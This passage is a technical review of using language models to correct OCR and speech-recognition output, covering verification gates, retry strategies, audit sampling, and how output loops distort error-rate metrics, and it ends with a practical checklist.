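| Model that wrote the rewrite | Error rate without gate | With gate | Preference without gate | With gate |
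|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.84% | 1.53% | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.46% | 1.19% | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained further on this task | 1.40% | 1.14% | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1.58% | 1.16% | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.49% | 1.06% | 0.61 | 0.84 |

The gate removed between 17% and 29% of the remaining errors. It also worked on Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen2.5-72B, although its training data included no output from either model.

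A version of the gate that needs only the two texts also lowered the error rates of three competition teams, from 1.06% to 0.96%, from 1.76% to 1.57% and from 2.09% to 1.21%. But it raised the rate of the winning run, by the French national library and Mistral AI, from 0.50% to 0.65%, and that of the same team's second-best run from 0.71% to 0.77%. Fonseca Cacho explains that when most of a system's changes are right, most of the changes the gate rejects are right too.

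For example, suppose a gate rejects 60% of the bad changes and 10% of the good ones, and every change matters equally. If 70 of a model's 100 changes are good, the gate removes 18 bad ones and loses 7 good ones. If 95 are good, it removes 3 bad ones and loses 9 or 10 good ones. A gate therefore needs to be tested on the model whose changes it will filter, and a strong correction model may do better without a gate.

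Fonseca Cacho didn't test the gate on loops. His pipeline replaced truncated outputs with the OCR text before they reached the gate, and the gate takes at most 256 tokens, so only the beginning of a long loop would reach it. It makes sense to remove loops first and then use the gate to check for unnecessary changes inside the text.

### Verification in speech correction

Language models used to correct speech recognisers' transcripts have similar problems. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* that a plain request to correct a transcript could produce a loop, a continuation or an empty output. When the transcript was "where is the nist hotel", the model replied that it couldn't answer the question.

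Their method first has the model judge whether the sentence contains an error, and leaves the sentence alone if not. Otherwise the model follows fixed steps in which it locates the suspicious word, considers its pronunciation, lists similar-sounding candidates and picks one. The model repeats these steps until it is more confident in the correction than in the original or runs out of attempts. Finally, the method checks whether the answer has the required format and whether the model completed every step, and keeps the original sentence if either check fails.

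Fang and colleagues added the stages one at a time, using DeepSeek-V2 on a set of Mandarin recordings:

| Stages in use | Character error rate |
|---|---|
| No correction | 5.06% |
| Plain request | 53.10% |
| + asking first whether there is an error | 8.19% |
| + fixed steps | 7.05% |
| + repeated attempts | 4.89% |
| + final verification | 4.69% |

Asking first brought by far the largest gain, because most of the added errors were extra text. Even so, the model made the transcripts worse until Fang and colleagues let it try repeatedly. The final check rejected 347 corrections. Of the 1,568 sentences that changed, 383 went from wrong to right and 98 from right to wrong, or about one good sentence spoiled for every four repaired.

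Here the model checks its own output, which is a weaker safeguard than comparing that output with the input. The full method also used about four times as many input tokens and three times as many output tokens as the plain request.

### Running the page again

Under greedy decoding, retrying with the same input normally produces the same output, so the retry has to change something. Barlow, Chicklore and colleagues (2025), in *Open LLM-based actionable incidental finding extraction from [18F]fluorodeoxyglucose PET-CT radiology reports*, changed the decoding method. Their model, a Llama-3.1-8B with extra training, reads reports on cancer scans and extracts sentences about unexpected findings that need follow-up. The output has to be valid JSON so that other software can use it.

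The program decodes greedily first. If the result isn't valid JSON, it samples with a temperature of 0.5 and top-p of 0.5, up to five times. If every attempt fails, it returns an empty answer in valid JSON, which the evaluation counts as wrong.

On 460 reports from another hospital, greedy decoding failed on only one report, apparently in the same way on all five attempts, and the fallback fixed it. This raised accuracy only from 79.2% to 79.3% because failures were rare. Beam search with 4 or 8 beams never produced invalid JSON, but it found only 39% to 41% of the relevant sentences, compared with 47% for greedy decoding.

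These sampling settings are probably too restrictive to break loops. With p at 0.5, top-p often keeps only the most probable token, so the retry picks the same token as greedy decoding.

Document-reading systems also retry failed output at higher temperatures, as Whisper does. *olmOCR 2* (2025) starts at 0.1 and adds 0.1, up to a maximum of 0.8, each time the model fails to produce an end token. *PUMA* (2026), a Polish benchmark, starts at 0 and, when a record loops, adds 0.3 at a time until the answer has the right format. Both raise the temperature only for pages that failed, so the other pages keep the accuracy of near-greedy decoding.

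Changing the prompt or the output format can also help. *olmOCR 2* switched its output from JSON to YAML, which has fewer brackets and quotation marks, and the model then needed far fewer retries. The prompts of the earlier version, *olmOCR* (2025), contain randomly chosen pieces of text from the PDF. A retry draws new pieces, which sometimes removes the one that caused the trouble.

Commercial services can give different results even with identical settings. Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026), in *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, used two such services to transcribe interviews about Skagway, Alaska, from worn cassettes recorded in the 1970s and 1980s. In the main run, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a word error rate of 283% on one cassette side. The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. Five reruns with the same prompt gave a median of 41%, and only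 one exceeded 100%. On another side, the five reruns ranged from 144% to 525%. Retrying is therefore worthwhile, but it needs a limit, and the checks have to run on every attempt.

Retries also make the errors that the detector misses more important. The winning competition team used a judging step that flagged suspicious corrections and triggered up to three retries. This cut the share of flagged passages from 42% to 6%, but the passages that were no longer flagged could still contain errors. Suppose half of all attempts on a difficult page are faulty, and the detector catches 90% of the faulty ones and never flags a good one. Of 100 attempts, 50 good ones and 5 faulty ones pass, so 9% of the accepted outputs are faulty. On an easy page where only 2% of attempts are faulty, 0.2% of the accepted outputs are. Pages that needed a retry should therefore get a larger share of the manual checking.

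### Building a labelled sample

To measure how well the procedure works, someone has to read a sample of outputs next to their inputs and mark the excess text. Error rates can't replace this check. Barański and colleagues found invented words in transcripts with word error rates as low as 6.25%, and the error rates of clean and faulty transcripts overlapped heavily.

An audit can look better than it is if it draws equally from flagged and unflagged outputs. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tests a detector for synthetic speech that flags clips for being too long. Two of the researchers listened to 100 flagged and 100 unflagged clips and found 54 faulty clips among the flagged ones and 3 among the others. They report a recall of 94.7%, because the detector had caught 54 of 57. But in most collections, unflagged outputs far outnumber flagged ones. If $f$ is the flagged share of the collection,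 $P$ the precision and $m$ the share of unflagged outputs that are faulty, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{f P}{f P + (1 - f)\, m}$$

With 5% of clips flagged, the same audit implies that the detector would catch 0.027 / (0.027 + 0.0285), or 49%, of the faults.

The unflagged sample also has to be large. If 100 unflagged pages contain no faults, the true fault rate among unflagged pages could still be about 3%, or almost 300 pages in a collection of ten thousand. If 300 pages contain no faults, the upper limit falls to about 1%.

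What goes into the sample matters as much as its size:

- Blank pages and silent recordings belong in it. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), every OpenAI version of Whisper wrote words for all 4,421 clips that contained no speech.
- Faulty outputs should come from the model in use. In the same study, the turbo version of Whisper looped on only 17.2% of the clips chosen because the large version had looped on them.
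- Every kind of material needs to be present. The competition had no development data for one of its two French newspaper sets, and on that set EditVeto raised the error rate for four of the five rewriting models.

One part of the sample should be used to choose the thresholds and another to report the results. All versions of a page must stay in the same part. Fonseca Cacho's training data contained some book pages at three levels of OCR noise, so he kept all passages with the same correct text together when he set aside data for choosing the threshold. He picked the threshold that gave the largest total reduction in errors on that data, which accounts for both the corrections lost and the damage prevented.

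Testing a procedure that cuts text should include measuring the share of good text it removes, as well as the precision and recall of its flags. Aligning the output with the correct text before and after the repair shows how many correct characters had a match before but not after. Pages that lost a whole line should be counted separately, because a loss of 60 characters on one page in fifty hardly changes the total.

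### What a few loops do to an average

Cochran and colleagues tested whether it helps to give a transcription service the names and local vocabulary of an interview. They transcribed 19 cassette sides, about 10.6 hours of audio, with two services and three kinds of prompt. Of the 114 transcripts, 12 had word error rates above 100%. Eight of these, all from Gemini, contained loops in which a single passage repeated between 46 and 3,924 times. The other four were fluent text that hardly matched the reference.

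When every word of the corpus counted equally, the added information seemed to lower Gemini's error rate by 9.5 points, but the median change per cassette side was only 0.4 points. Nearly all of the apparent gain came from a few sides with looping output, including one whose error rate fell from 410% to 140%.

The effect is easy to reproduce. Take 1,000 recordings of 300 words, each with 15 substituted words, and suppose that five of the transcripts also contain a loop of 3,000 extra words:

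| How the errors are averaged | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean word error rate | 10.0% |
| Mean, with each recording limited to 100% | 5.5% |
| Mean of the match error rate per recording | 5.4% |
| Match error rate over all words together | 9.5% |
| Mean, with at most four errors per run of extra words | 5.0% |
| Median | 5.0% |

Loops in 0.5% of the transcripts double the ordinary mean error rate. The match error rate never exceeds 100%, because its denominator also includes insertions, but this limits the effect of loops only when the rate is computed separately for each recording. When it is computed over all words together, the loops still add 15,000 errors and only 15,000 words to a denominator of 300,000. The competition ranks its teams by this pooled rate within each test set, so a single long loop can change a ranking.

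The last two rows have the opposite problem of showing almost no sign of the loops. *asr_eval* (2026) proposes the limit of four on the grounds that one word repeated 100 times does less harm than 100 scattered errors. Its developers acknowledge that the limit also reduces the penalty for long invented passages, which do more harm. The median can also miss a real decline. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, the mean character error rate tripled from one version of the model to another while the median barely changed.

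Papers differ in how they score looping output, so their results are not comparable without knowing which method each used. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026) scores loops as they are, although one model looped in 3.37% of its outputs. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) excludes failed pages and reports how many there were. The count is informative, since Gemma4-E4B failed on 7.2% of the Chinese pages and none of the English ones, but the model's error rate then covers only the pages it handled. *FBK's Long-form SpeechLLMs for IWSLT 2026 Instruction Following* (2026) deletes repetitions with a search pattern before scoring, which is fair if users of the system also get the cleaned text.

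The best practice is to report error rates both with and without a cap. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) caps each recording's error rate at 100%, and also gives the uncapped rate and the share of recordings above 100%.

The preference score is also useful because a looping page can count against a system only once. One competition team had a preference score of 0.595 on the French texts, so it improved many more passages than it damaged. Yet it raised the pooled error rate from 1.76% to 1.85%. A few badly damaged passages would explain this, and finding and restoring them would probably have brought the error rate below that of the uncorrected text.

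Small differences between two settings may also be due to chance. When Cochran and colleagues transcribed four cassette sides five more times with gpt-4o-transcribe, the difference between two prompts ranged from −10.2 to +25.0 points, with a median of +0.2. Comparing two decoding settings on a service like this requires several runs of each.

### When the scoring forgives the wrong length

A scoring program that aligns the output with the correct text can hide the fault that the procedure is meant to fix. Amit and colleagues compared scoring by position with scoring by Needleman-Wunsch alignment, with 1 point for a match and no penalty for gaps. Suppose the correct answer is the list 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 and the model writes only 1, 3. By position, only the first number is right, so precision (the share of the output that is correct) is 50% and recall (the share of the correct answer that was found)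 is 20%. With alignment, both numbers match, so recall doubles to 40% even though three numbers are still missing. Precision rises to 100%, although the paper gives 40%, apparently because it counts the gaps as output.

Recall is misleading for loops. If the correct text is "a b c d" and the output is "a b c d c d c d", alignment finds all four letters and recall is 100%. Precision is 50%, because half of the output has no match. Scoring by position works poorly for scanned pages, since one missing character near the top would make nearly everything after it count as wrong. The solution is to align the texts and count every unmatched character as an error, as the character error rate does.

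The test must also score the procedure's complete output. Local alignment ignores unmatched ends, so a procedure that cuts nothing will score as well as one that removes every preamble.

### Checklist

1. Save the input, the raw output and the repaired output of every page.
2. Cut a preamble or tail only if the alignment reaches the end of the input.
3. Resume unfinished pages from the last matched sentence, without the loop in the context.
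4. Rerun failed pages at a higher temperature, with a fixed number of attempts and all checks on each one.
5. Keep the OCR text when the attempts run out, and record that the page is uncorrected.
6. Label flagged and unflagged pages from every kind of material, including blank ones, and repeat this after a change of model.
7. Choose thresholds on one part of the sample, then report precision, recall and the share of good text cut on the other.
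8. Report the mean and the median error rate, the number of loops, and how many pages ended up worse than their input.
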